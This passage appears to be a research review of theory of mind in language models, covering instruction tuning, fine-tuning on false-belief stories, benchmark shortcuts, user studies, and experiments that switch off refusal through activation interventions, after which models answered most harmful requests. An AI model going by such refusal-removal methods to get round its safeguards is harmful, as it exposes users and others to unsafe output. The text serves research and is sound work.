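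The published figures for Olmo 2 13B are hard to reconcile. Trott and colleagues report a score at or near 74.5% for the base version, while Kouwenhoven and colleagues' figures average 64%. The second group tested a checkpoint from before midtraining and calculated word probabilities slightly differently, and either difference could explain the gap. If midtraining is the reason, some of the improvement happened before instruction tuning. But Kouwenhoven and colleagues saw no clear change during midtraining.

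They also compared base and modified versions across 17 models from six families and report that instruction tuning and reasoning training both improved accuracy. Instruction tuning raised the log-odds of a correct answer (not of one location over another) by an estimated 0.33 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.57), and reasoning training raised them by 0.74 (0.10 to 1.39). For a model that was right half the time, instruction tuning would raise accuracy from 50% to 58%, and reasoning training would raise it to 68%.

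Kouwenhoven and colleagues call these overall gains, but they probably apply to only one of the four conditions. In such a regression, the main estimate usually describes a reference condition, and further estimates show how the other conditions differ from it. The reference here seems to be false belief with "thinks". The estimate for replacing "thinks" with an action is −1.11, and the adjustment for true belief is +2.07. On this reading, an action ending would lower accuracy on false beliefs by 1.11 and raise it on true beliefs by 0.96, which matches the pattern the researchers describe.

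If this reading is right, their other estimates give the following changes from the base model:

| Condition | Instruction tuning | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, "thinks" | +0.33 | +0.74 |
| False belief, action | +0.70 | −0.35 |
| True belief, "thinks" | Not reported | −0.19 |

So the larger of the two gains from instruction tuning is in the same condition that improved in Olmo 2 13B. Reasoning training helps where the word "thinks" already points to the right answer, and seems to hurt slightly elsewhere. However, Kouwenhoven and colleagues scored every model on the probability of the next word. The reasoning models had no chance to reason first, so this isn't a fair test of how they perform in normal use. Claude did better on altered stories when de Haan and colleagues let it write out its reasoning.

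Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that post-training helps, but that only a model that does well in all four conditions would show genuine theory of mind. None of the Olmo 2 base models in the table comes close to meeting that standard, and instruction tuning did little to improve their weakest results on true beliefs.

### New ability or better expression?

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) found a far larger effect on a test of second-order beliefs. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 9% and the instruction-tuned version 94%, where guessing would give 50%. Base models of every size up to 32B failed by reporting an object's true colour instead of the colour a character would name. Instruction-tuned models smaller than about 7B also failed.

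The same paper gives a reason to doubt that this is a new ability. Base models with 7B and 14B weights could get top scores when they had an explicit scaffold, meaning extra structure that guides the model towards the answer. So they may already have had most of the ability they needed, and tuning may have taught them to use it without help. But the scaffold may have done part of the reasoning for them. To check, researchers could give base and tuned models scaffolds of increasing strength and see how much help each needs.

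Looking inside the models could provide more direct evidence. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) does this for a different behaviour, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. It compares the same attention heads (components that carry information between parts of a text) in the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Tuning hardly changed the heads that retrieve the answer. The heads that carry the user's opinion already had an effect in the base model, but the effect of the ten strongest more than doubled after tuning, from 0.051 to 0.116.

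Researchers could look in the same way for components that respond to whether David saw Marta move the wine. If those components work equally well in the base model and only the later steps towards an answer differ, tuning has improved how the model expresses an ability it already had. If the base model's activations contain no information about David's absence, but his absence affects the tuned model's answers, that would suggest a new ability. Classifiers like Laubrock's are a simpler way to detect this information, but they can't show that the model uses it.

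The questions about Marta would be an easier test to run. Rivière and colleagues asked these only of pretraining checkpoints. Marta always knows the new location, but Olmo 2 13B leaned towards the original one when asked what she "thinks". Tuning should make this mistake less common if it helps the model keep track of who knows what, but more common if it only makes the model more inclined to name the original location.

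Researchers could also vary the training itself. Hu and colleagues endorse an earlier proposal to train some models on text containing words such as "know" and "believe" and others on text without them, and then compare their theory of mind. Researchers could do the same with instruction tuning by giving two copies of one base model the same instruction data, but removing every example about what people know, believe or want from one copy's data. If both copies improved equally on the David passages, the gain would have come from learning to answer rather than from learning about minds. Olmo 2's base models and instruction-tuning data are public, so other researchers could run this experiment.

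## Does training on theory-of-mind tasks produce a general ability?

Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow requests, so any change in its theory of mind is a side effect. Researchers have also trained models directly on false-belief stories. This raises scores on similar stories, often by 30 points or more, but researchers disagree about how far the gain extends beyond the training stories.

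One can picture the possibilities as a ladder. Suppose a model has learned to answer questions about thousands of computer-generated stories like the one about David's wine. Researchers could then test it on:

1. **New stories from the same generator**, perhaps with more characters or more deeply nested beliefs.
2. **Another test of the same mental state**, which still asks where people think things are, but with stories from a different source.
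3. **Another mental state**, such as whether David is disappointed or Marta is being sarcastic.
4. **Live interaction**, in which a person describes a problem and the model has to work out what they know and want.

### Stories with known answers

Training on theory-of-mind tasks requires thousands of questions with reliable answers. Writing them by hand would take too long, so researchers often use a program that generates stories and records who saw what, and they take the answers from that record.

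Researchers can then use supervised fine-tuning to teach the model the answers directly, or reinforcement learning to reward its own attempts, which usually include some written reasoning. A common reinforcement-learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward for the attempt − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group

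Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) used groups of eight attempts per question. Each attempt earned 2 points for a right answer or −2 for a wrong one, plus or minus 0.5 for the format. Suppose two attempts are right and six are wrong, all in the required format. The rewards are 2.5 and −1.5, with an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.73. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

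*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ExploreToM, a story generator that several later studies rely on. Its characters enter rooms, move objects and tell each other things, and every action has rules for updating what each character believes. The program also allows one-sided knowledge, as when David looks back through the window and Marta doesn't notice him.

Most random combinations of actions make poor tests. In at least 78% of the stories that Sclar and colleagues generated at random, no question depended on whose beliefs it was about. ExploreToM therefore searches for hard stories with a standard algorithm called A*, which extends the partial stories with the lowest value of

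*f* = *g* + *h*

Here *g* is the share of questions about the story so far that a chosen model answers correctly, and *h* is lower if the story seems likely to meet further requirements, such as a certain number of characters. The search therefore keeps extending stories whose questions the model tends to get wrong. With some kinds of action, GPT-4o answered only 9% of the resulting questions correctly. A language model can then rewrite the list of events as natural prose. A human checker agreed with the recorded answers to 99% of the questions before this rewriting and 89% after it.

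Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 79,700 ExploreToM questions. The model's score on ToMi, the collection of Sally-like stories that Wilf and colleagues used, rose from 68% to 95%. ToMi is a different test from ExploreToM but closely related, because its characters only enter rooms, leave them and move objects, and ExploreToM includes all three actions.

Results on the other tests varied. The score rose from 30% to 59% on HI-ToM and from 75% to 81% on BigToM, which also asks what characters will do, but it stayed near zero on FANToM's conversations. Sclar and colleagues suspect these conversations were too long, since they can exceed 1,000 tokens and the training texts had up to 300.

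### Supervised or reinforcement training?

Lu and colleagues trained each of their Qwen 2.5 models both ways, using stories from HI-ToM's generator and ExploreToM. They left fourth-order questions out of the training data and used ExploreToM's stories only in bare form. These are the scores before training, after reinforcement learning (RL) and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT):

| Size | Fourth-order questions: before / RL / SFT | ToMi: before / RL / SFT | ExploreToM rewritten as prose: before / RL / SFT |
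|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24% / 86% / 88% | 29% / 54% / 78% | 55% / 73% / 70% |
| 1.5B | 25% / 89% / 86% | 54% / 76% / 76% | 44% / 71% / 75% |
| 3B | 28% / 88% / 93% | 48% / 80% / 80% | 50% / 78% / 75% |
| 7B | 29% / 83% / 94% | 55% / 74% / 81% | 45% / 75% / 78% |

Supervised fine-tuning did better in eight of these twelve comparisons, although it gave the models no practice in reasoning. Model size also mattered less than one might expect, as the smallest model scored within 6 points of the 7B model on fourth-order questions after supervised training.

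Model size made more difference to what the models wrote. During reinforcement learning, the 1.5B model's responses became 88% shorter while its score on HI-ToM nearly doubled. The two smallest models often just repeated the answer or copied the structure of the prompt, which Lu and colleagues call "reasoning collapse". A 7B model built for long texts continued to write about who had seen what.

To test whether the models' reasoning was useful, the researchers removed its concluding sentence and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's score on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 77.3% with reasoning from the long-text 7B model, and to 55.8% with reasoning from the 3B model. This is decent evidence that the larger model's reasoning was better, though the answer may sometimes have appeared before the last sentence.

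Oh and colleagues found a similar divide. They trained models to write a short rule before answering, such as "if David didn't see the wine move, he will look in the garage". Rules from models with at least 3B weights usually raised GPT-4o-mini's score, but rules from smaller models lowered it, even though the smaller models had mostly improved on the tests.

Supervised fine-tuning also reduced the models' scores on school mathematics problems almost to zero, while reinforcement learning left them about the same. The supervised models had learned to answer immediately, which may explain the drop, since these problems have to be worked out step by step.

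### When the hardest questions become the easiest

Sarangi and Salam noticed something odd when they trained a 7B model on HI-ToM with reinforcement learning:

| Training questions | First-order | Second-order | Third-order | Fourth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First- to third-order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| Fourth-order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |

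A model that had learned to reason about nested beliefs should do better on questions involving one belief than on questions involving four. But after training on first- to third-order questions, which involve one to three nested beliefs, the model did best on fourth-order questions, which it had not been trained on. After training only on fourth-order questions, it did much worse on simple questions than it had without any training.

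*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) offers a probable explanation. To answer a HI-ToM question such as "Where does Nathan think Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are?", a model can usually ignore Emma and Jack and find where the beans were when Nathan left. This rule correctly answers 95% of all HI-ToM questions and 99% of third- and fourth-order ones.

Lu and colleagues used HI-ToM's generator for their fourth-order questions too, so a model that knew only this rule might have matched their best scores. That doesn't prove that their models used the rule, since a model can fail to find a shortcut. Oh and colleagues' best model, for example, scored only 68% on HI-ToM after training on 720 of its questions.

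Zhong and colleagues looked for shortcuts by asking a language model to suggest simple rules that might give the right answers, then testing each rule on questions the model hadn't seen. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always choosing the most common answer, by at least 20 points. They also checked whether surface features, such as the length of an option, predicted the right answer. They found shortcuts in ExploreToM, FANToM, ToMi and HI-ToM. They found none in four other collections, including OpenToM, though the search may have missed some.

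Zhong and colleagues accept that tests a model can solve with shortcuts can still be useful for evaluation. Training on them is riskier because it rewards the model whenever a shortcut works.

### From one test to another

Sarangi and Salam trained seven models on different combinations of HI-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, then tested them on OpenToM, which none had been trained on. The starting model scored 59.2% when it reasoned step by step, and the trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. Training on FANToM's two-option questions raised the score on those questions from 27% to 91.5%, but the gain did not carry over to a new question format. When the model had to list the characters who knew something in the same kind of conversation, it scored 40.9%, compared with 43% before training.

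This is compatible with the ToMi gains in the study by Lu and colleagues. HI-ToM is a successor to ToMi and uses the same kind of short, formulaic sentences, while OpenToM has longer stories written by a language model.

Similarity doesn't explain everything, though. Three groups trained models on ExploreToM alone and tested them on HI-ToM, with conflicting results:

| Study | Starting model | Before | After |
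|---|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 30% | 59% |
| Sarangi and Salam | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44% | 37% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44% | 34–35% |

The loss doesn't seem to come from the training method, since Zhong and colleagues saw it with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, both with and without written reasoning. The amount of data may matter, as Sarangi and Salam used only 900 ExploreToM questions. The balance of answers may also matter. Lu and colleagues found that "yes" was the right answer to 22% of ExploreToM's questions and "no" to only 4%, and they left out yes-or-no questions because this imbalance had harmed learning. Settling the matter would require training both starting models on the same questions.

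The comparison between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning changes when the training collection has no known shortcuts. On OpenToM, Zhong and colleagues raised a 7B model's score from 46% to 83% with supervised fine-tuning, and to 89% with reinforcement learning and written reasoning. Reinforcement learning without the reasoning reached only 79%. With the reasoning, it did better than supervised fine-tuning on second-order questions and questions about characters' attitudes, but the two methods tied at 95% on first-order questions.

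So supervised training may look as good as reinforcement learning in some studies because their questions are easy to answer without reasoning. Zhong and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning with reasoning transferred better to unfamiliar collections of questions. This result is the best evidence against the pessimistic conclusion of Sarangi and Salam, who trained only on collections in which Zhong's group later found shortcuts.

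Reasoning training that isn't aimed at theory of mind has had mixed effects. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary models from the same series. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench, but the ordinary models did better in every pairing on ToMATO, a conversation test, and in most comparisons on HI-ToM. Written reasoning helped Claude with the altered stories by de Haan and colleagues, so its value seems to depend on the test.

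### Better at minds or better at following events?

A model could improve on many of these tests by keeping better track of what happens. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* suggests that the gain might be large. On MuMA-ToM, a test with several characters, GPT-4o scored 41.8% when it reasoned step by step and 88.8% with a checked record of events, without any training on beliefs.

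Sclar and colleagues found a similar weakness. GPT-4o correctly answered 58% of ExploreToM questions where the answer depended on whose belief was asked about, but only 37% of those where every character would have given the same answer and the model just had to follow the story.

However, the content of the training stories mattered. Sclar and colleagues varied the share of stories in which characters' beliefs differed and found that a high share was crucial for doing well on ToMi. If training only improved general reading, stories in which all the characters believed the same thing should have worked about as well.

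### Another mental state

Very few results show whether training on beliefs helps with anything else. The table gives the change in points from the starting model:

| Study | Training data | New stories from the same source | Another test of beliefs | Another mental state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | ExploreToM | Score stays high with more actions and up to two more people | ToMi +27, HI-ToM +29, FANToM no gain | BigToM +6, but this mixes beliefs and actions |
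| Lu and colleagues | HI-ToM's generator and ExploreToM | Fourth-order questions +54 to +77 | ToMi +19 to +48 | Not tested |
| Sarangi and Salam | HI-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM | +28 to +65 when trained on one collection | OpenToM −2 to +3 | Not tested |
| Zhong and colleagues (7B) | ExploreToM | +32 to +34 | HI-ToM −8 to −10 | Not tested |
| Zhong and colleagues (7B) | OpenToM | +43 with RL and reasoning | Gains reported on unfamiliar collections | Attitudes were already in the training data |
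| Oh and colleagues | BigToM, HI-ToM, ToMi and OpenToM | +29 on average with rules | Not tested | Not tested |

Oh and colleagues wanted their short rules to close the gap that Gu and colleagues found in SimpleToM, where models can identify what a character is aware of but fail to predict what the character will do. But they didn't test their models on SimpleToM. Only one of their four tests, BigToM, includes questions about actions, and the rules made little difference to the larger models' scores on it. The 7B model, for example, scored 93.1% with rules and 92.8% with ordinary written reasoning. Both scores are close to the maximum, so BigToM couldn't have shown much improvement.

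CogToM would be a good way to fill this gap. Researchers could train a model only on false-belief tasks about where people think objects are, then score it separately on CogToM's tasks on emotions, desires and sarcasm. If the model improved only on false-belief tasks, the training would have taught it something much narrower than theory of mind.

### Does it help the people who use the model?

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (May 2026), Gong, Chen and colleagues tested four ways of improving theory of mind in GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. One prompt asks the model to anticipate what the user may need next. Another, adapted from the two-step prompt of Wilf and colleagues, asks it to consider the user's point of view. The other two methods were supervised fine-tuning on ExploreToM stories and the reinforcement learning of Lu and colleagues, which could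 be applied only to Llama. Gong, Chen and colleagues rewrote the training stories in the first person by changing one character's name to "I".

They first used simulated conversations covering nine tasks. Seven had a definite goal: five subjects from mathematics to moral reasoning, plus document editing and programming. None of the four methods produced a statistically significant improvement on these seven. The other two tasks were mental health counselling and emotional support, scored on seven qualities such as listening, empathy and ethics. The prompts improved these scores, especially with GPT-4o, whose overall counselling score rose from 7.37 to 7.58 with either prompt. These gains may have little to do with theory of mind, because the first prompt also tells the model to keep a supportive tone.

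One hundred people recruited online then took part in a user study. Each chose a personal problem, such as a job crisis or academic pressure, and discussed it over three rounds with unlabelled versions of one of the two models. They ranked the replies in every round, and the conversation continued from their favourite.

Llama after reinforcement learning is the most informative case, because it had clearly improved on a story test that wasn't part of its training:

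| Measure | Starting model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi in the first person | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Mathematics, physics and moral questions solved with a simulated user | 71.4% | 70.8% |
| Counselling, overall score | 7.37 | 7.38 |
| Emotional support, overall score | 7.45 | 7.39 |
| Average rank given by users (1 is best, 5 is worst) | 3.09 | 3.08 |
| Share of replies that users ranked first | 19.2% | 11.3% |

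Fine-tuning raised the score on stories by 20 points but brought no visible benefit in conversation. The emotional support score fell by a small but statistically significant amount. The ethics score also fell significantly on both support tasks, from 5.85 to 5.50 and from 5.92 to 5.52, so fine-tuning may have reduced safety as well.

People hardly agreed on how to rank the versions of either model. Kendall's *W*, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.015 for the GPT-4o versions and 0.004 for the Llama versions. Gong and colleagues suggest that the differences were too small for people to notice, or that people wanted different things from the conversation. A small average preference could still exist.

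The other comparisons provide weaker evidence about transfer because training produced smaller gains on the tasks themselves. Supervised fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's score on the first-person version of HI-ToM only from 49% to 52%, so a large effect in conversation would have been surprising. The training stories were also very different from counselling. Even with a name changed to "I", they were still about things like who saw a letter opener go into a briefcase. Training on real conversations might work better, but it would require a way to check what the person believed or wanted, which a story generator provides automatically.

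## Does safety training weaken theory of mind?

Developers have good reasons to stop chatbots from claiming to be conscious. Kim and colleagues point to research suggesting that such claims can reinforce delusions in vulnerable users. But a model that learns to deny having a mind may also become reluctant to attribute beliefs and feelings to anything, which its developers didn't intend. It might then get worse at working out what David believes about the wine. Kim and colleagues tested whether this happens.

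### Why the two might be connected

The worry that safety training weakens theory of mind rests partly on an analogy with people. Human theory of mind includes thinking about one's own mental states, and some researchers regard anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in animals and objects, as theory of mind applied more widely. Another reason for the worry is that a single component of a language model often contributes to several unrelated behaviours, so training that targets one of them can alter the others.

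In humans, the link between anthropomorphism and theory of mind is less clear than the analogy suggests. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* (Hortensius, Kent and colleagues, 2021) treats the overlap as an assumption that needs testing. *Seeing More Than Human* (Atherton and Cross, 2018) reviews research on autistic people, who have traditionally scored lower on many theory-of-mind tests but take more interest in anthropomorphic characters, and may judge mental states better when the character is a cartoon or an animal. *Imagining Others’ Minds*, a paper on children's role play, cites a study in which about half of autistic adults personified objects. The study's researchers suggested that anthropomorphism may come from difficulty in reasoning about minds. So a person can attribute minds to many things without being especially good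 at reasoning about them, and the same could be true of a model.

There is better evidence that developers train models to deny consciousness. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced these denials through Olmo 2's public training data. They were almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example dialogues for supervised fine-tuning. That stage taught the model to speak as an AI by default, and preference training then suppressed its remaining claims to be conscious. The models in this study had at most 1.4 billion weights. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, found that models with up to 120 billion weights consistently denied being sentient while attributing consciousness to humans.

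### What switching off refusal did to mind attribution

Kim and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, each with and without an intervention on its internal activations that switches off refusal. With the intervention, the models answered most of the harmful requests in a standard test.

To measure mind attribution, the researchers adapted a questionnaire that psychologists use with people. The model answers questions such as "To what extent does a cheetah experience emotions?" on a scale from 0 to 10. Other questions are about whether a car has free will, the ocean has consciousness or chatbots have minds of their own. The researchers also asked each model whether it was conscious, sentient, an agent or a person, and whether it had a soul. They asked every model each question 100 times in each condition, and the model reasoned in writing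 before it answered.

Switching off refusal raised the average ratings by these amounts:

| Subject | All three models | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | +2.07 | +1.26 | +3.16 | +1.75 |
| Chatbots | +2.28 | +1.82 | +3.41 | +1.61 |
| Technology, such as cars and robots | +2.13 | +1.56 | +3.55 | +1.26 |
| Natural things, such as mountains | +2.32 | +1.42 | +4.11 | +1.41 |
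| Animals | +1.63 | +0.88 | +2.92 | +1.07 |
| Humans | +0.74 | +0.38 | +0.55 | +1.28 |

For the three models together, every increase except the one for humans is clearly significant. Refusals can't explain the difference, because over 99% of the answers were usable in both conditions.

The same team repeated the survey in July 2026 for *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, which compares the models' ratings with those of 500 American adults who took the survey in 2023:

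| Subject | People | Starting models | Safety-removed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 |
| Natural things | 2.36 | 2.26 | 4.33 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 |

The starting models rated animals much lower than people did, and switching off refusal closed most of that gap. On the other three subjects (chatbots, mountains and cars), the starting models were already within 0.2 points of people's ratings, and switching off refusal moved them almost 2 points away. So the title's claim about restoring human beliefs fits only the ratings for animals.

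The averages also hide large differences between the models. In the July results, Llama 3 8B rated its own consciousness at 5.3 out of 10 even with its refusals intact, which is not a clear denial, while Gemma 2 9B rated its own at 0.0. The effect on Gemma 2 9B depended heavily on whether it reasoned before answering. In the March study, its rating rose by 1.97 points when it did and by 0.22 when it didn't. Reasoning made an even larger difference on a question about belief in God, where Gemma 2 2B's answer rose by 6 points on a 10-point scale with written reasoning and didn't change without it.

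The survey covers only mental properties, so a model that had simply become more willing to agree, or to give high numbers, would appear to attribute more mind to everything. The small increase for humans counts somewhat against this explanation, but the models already rated humans at about 7 out of 10, which left less room for an increase. A few questions about non-mental properties, such as a robot's durability or speed, would have shown whether the explanation was right.

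### What it did to theory-of-mind scores

Kim and colleagues gave the same models three theory-of-mind tests: MoToMQA, HI-ToM, and the awareness and behaviour questions from SimpleToM. For comparison, they also used MoToMQA's factual statements and MMLU, which contains exam questions from many subjects. None of the changes in scores was statistically significant, and they conclude that theory of mind and mind attribution are "dissociable", meaning that one can change without the other.

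An equivalence test is more useful here. Kim and colleagues didn't run one, but their supplement gives the standard errors needed for it. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the results are:

| Test | Questions | Change in points | Standard error | 90% interval | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA, mental states | 70 | +2.4 | 3.7 | −3.8 to 8.5 | Not shown |
| HI-ToM | 200 | −4.2 | 2.5 | −8.3 to 0.0 | Not shown |
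| SimpleToM | 400 | +0.8 | 1.6 | −1.9 to 3.4 | Yes |
| MoToMQA, facts | 70 | +3.8 | 3.8 | −2.4 to 10.0 | Not shown |
| MMLU | 300 | +2.1 | 1.7 | −0.6 to 4.8 | Yes, narrowly |

SimpleToM is the only theory-of-mind test that passes, and it is the weakest of the three for this purpose. A model can do well on its awareness question by always answering "no". Kim and colleagues also combined the awareness and behaviour questions into one score, so a gain on one could have hidden a loss on the other.

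The paper gives a *p*-value of 0.063 for HI-ToM, close to the usual threshold of 0.05. But the change divided by its standard error is 4.167/2.521 = 1.65, which corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.10, so the evidence of a loss is weaker than the paper's figure suggests. The *p*-value of 0.752 for SimpleToM looks uncorrected, but it has been corrected for multiple comparisons, and the uncorrected value is about 0.64. Neither result is significant with these changes.

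These standard errors probably understate the true uncertainty. Kim and colleagues treated the questions as independent, although many of MoToMQA's statements are about the same story. Every change for a single model is a whole number of questions, so they also seem to have asked each theory-of-mind question only once per condition. Llama's change on the mental-state statements, for example, was −8.571 points, which is exactly 6 out of 70. With written reasoning, a second run of the same model might have scored several questions higher or lower.

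If safety training had damaged theory of mind and switching off refusal had undone the damage, scores should have risen. The upper end of the interval for the change in score is zero on HI-ToM and 3.4 points on SimpleToM. Only the MoToMQA interval allows an improvement of more than 5 points. The failed equivalence test on HI-ToM therefore suggests, if anything, that switching off refusal caused some loss, not that safety training did harm.

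The data also support a modest version of the dissociation, in which switching off refusal had a large effect on what these models said about minds and at most a moderate effect on how well they reasoned about them. A rise of 2 points in mind attribution is a fifth of the scale. An equivalent change in theory-of-mind accuracy would be 20 points, which is very unlikely. Even for the most uncertain result, on MoToMQA, the 95% interval for the three models together runs from −5.0 to 9.7 points.

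### The July results

The follow-up study tested the same three models on MoToMQA and HI-ToM again. This time the researchers apparently took each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the options, without written reasoning. A note under the results describes this method, but the methods section describes step-by-step prompts. The starting models scored 78.6% on MoToMQA's mental-state statements and 40.5% on HI-ToM, which left room for both gains and losses.

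The intervals were narrower, as expected with this kind of scoring. Switching off refusal changed the HI-ToM score by +0.2 points, with a 90% interval of about −1.5 to 1.8. This is within the 5-point margin, so HI-ToM now passes. MoToMQA changed by −1.4 points, with an interval of about −5.3 to 2.4, so it narrowly fails. Both intervals exclude a gain of 3 points or more. This is better evidence than the March results that switching off refusal doesn't uncover hidden ability, at least when the models answer directly. The follow-up doesn't report SimpleToM.

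The researchers also tested "consciousness steering", which strengthens the pattern linked to claims of consciousness. It raised the models' average self-rating on the survey from 2.2 to 7.0, compared with 4.8 when refusal was off. According to the paper's abstract, these shifts occurred "without impairing Theory of Mind capabilities", but under steering the HI-ToM score fell by 6.8 points (95% interval 3.5 to 10.1, *p* < 0.001). The MoToMQA score fell by 4.3 points, which was not significant.

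Steering probably also disrupts models more generally. The researchers chose a strength meant to keep MMLU accuracy within 4 points of the starting model's, and accuracy fell by 2.1 points. The loss on HI-ToM was about three times as large, though its long chains of nested beliefs may just be easier to disrupt than exam questions. Either way, the two abilities don't look entirely separate here. The models also reasoned less well about other minds when they claimed more mind for themselves, which is the opposite of what the original worry implies.

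In the follow-up's discussion, the researchers say that when the project began, all the models they studied did worse on theory-of-mind tasks when claims of consciousness were suppressed, and that this changed with each new model release. They call the change an engineering accomplishment. They give no scores and don't name the earlier models, so nobody can check how large the loss was or whether it would remain after accounting for the problems just described. If they are right, the worry was justified for some models, and later training methods removed the problem.

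### Llama's uneven result

The pooled figures in the March study combine three models that behaved quite differently. These are the changes on MoToMQA with written reasoning:

| Model | Mental states | Facts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −8.6 | +17.1 | −25.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +10.0 | −2.9 | +12.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +5.7 | −2.9 | +8.6 |
| All three | +2.4 | +3.8 | −1.4 |

The last column shows the difference in differences, with the factual statements as matched controls. After the researchers switched off refusal, Llama got six fewer mental-state statements right and twelve more factual ones, for a difference of −25.7 points. If the two sets of statements are independent, the standard error of this difference is √(6.2² + 7.0²) = 9.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −44 to −7.

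This apparent loss of theory of mind is large, but it is a post hoc finding, meaning it was noticed after the results were seen. The study has three models and five tests, each with and without written reasoning, which gives 30 results and many more possible contrasts between them. Some of those contrasts would look dramatic by chance. There were only 70 statements of each kind, and neither of Llama's changes is significant after the paper's correction for multiple comparisons.

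The pattern is also weaker when Llama answers without reasoning first. Its score on mental states then falls by 7.1 points and its score on facts rises by 4.3, a gap of 11.4 points with an interval of roughly −30 to 8. A rise of 17 points on facts would also need explaining, since there is no obvious reason why a model that refuses harmful requests should have trouble judging whether Arthur told Marta to go to the personnel department. The most likely explanation is random variation between two runs. The follow-up gives only pooled accuracy, so it can't confirm the result or rule it out. Testing Llama again on several hundred new statements, with several answers to each, would show whether the result holds.

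The two Gemma models moved the other way. Ranked by how much their ratings of themselves rose, the models come in the order Llama, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 2B. Their changes on MoToMQA's mental-state statements follow the same order, as one would expect if mind attribution and theory of mind were connected after all. But two rankings of three models have a one-in-six chance of matching by coincidence, and the HI-ToM changes don't follow this order. Finding out whether the two measures move together across models would take a sample more like the 41 models that Trott and colleagues tested.

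### What changed inside Llama

Kim and colleagues also looked for a connection in the models' internal activity. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, without altering refusals in either.

The comparison works with directions. Suppose researchers record a model's activity while it processes replies that refuse a harmful request, and again while it processes replies that comply. Subtracting one average from the other gives a list of numbers that describes how the two kinds of reply differ inside the model. Geometrically, this list is a direction. Kim and colleagues calculated three of them:

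- a safety direction, pointing towards replies that refuse a harmful request and away from replies that comply;
- a mind-attribution direction, pointing towards statements that robots, animals and other things have minds and away from denials;
- a theory-of-mind direction, pointing towards correct statements about the characters in MoToMQA and away from incorrect ones.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions *a* and *b* agree:

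cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The researchers calculated the similarity between the safety direction and each of the others in all 32 layers of both the base and tuned versions of the model.

After instruction tuning, the average similarity between the mind-attribution and refusal directions fell by 0.167, and the angle between them widened from about 100° to 110°. The tuned model therefore represents attributing minds to things as somewhat more opposed to refusing, or more like complying with a harmful request. For theory of mind, the average similarity rose by only 0.001, and the angle stayed at 86°.

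A model might also have linked refusal with any statement about robots and chatbots. To check this, the researchers used a kind of control that the survey lacked. They kept the same subjects but replaced the mental properties with physical or functional ones, such as a robot's durability or a cheetah's speed. The similarity then rose by 0.036, which was not significant, so the shift seems to depend on mental properties in particular.

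A second control, on unrelated topics, complicates the interpretation, because its similarity rose by 0.117 and this *was* significant. Instruction tuning evidently moves some directions that have nothing to do with minds, so zero change may not be the right standard for "unaffected". Theory of mind barely moved relative to the same-subject control, but relative to the unrelated topics it shifted towards opposition by about the same amount as their similarity rose.

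The size of the shift also varied between layers, which the average doesn't show. In the last layer, the angle between safety and theory of mind narrowed from 85° to 77°, an increase of about 0.14 in cosine similarity. Mind attribution shifted about three times as much in the same layer, in the opposite direction. An average close to zero can therefore include real shifts that cancel out. The very small *p*-values for mind attribution also call for some caution, because the tests treat the 32 layers as independent observations even though each layer builds on the output of the one before.

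A direction that separates correct from incorrect statements about characters may reflect correctness as much as it reflects minds. The angle between two directions also doesn't measure how well a model performs. A model could lose much of its theory of mind while the angle stayed at 86°, or keep all of it while the angle changed. The internal comparison makes the behavioural result more plausible but can't replace it.

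### Training against misuse, or training to deny?

Kim and colleagues say that training models against malicious use unintentionally suppresses mind attribution. Their evidence is the 260 harmful requests they used to locate refusal inside the models. Most of these requests were about things like cyberattacks. A language model rated how far each request treated the AI as having human qualities, and about 98% got the lowest possible rating.

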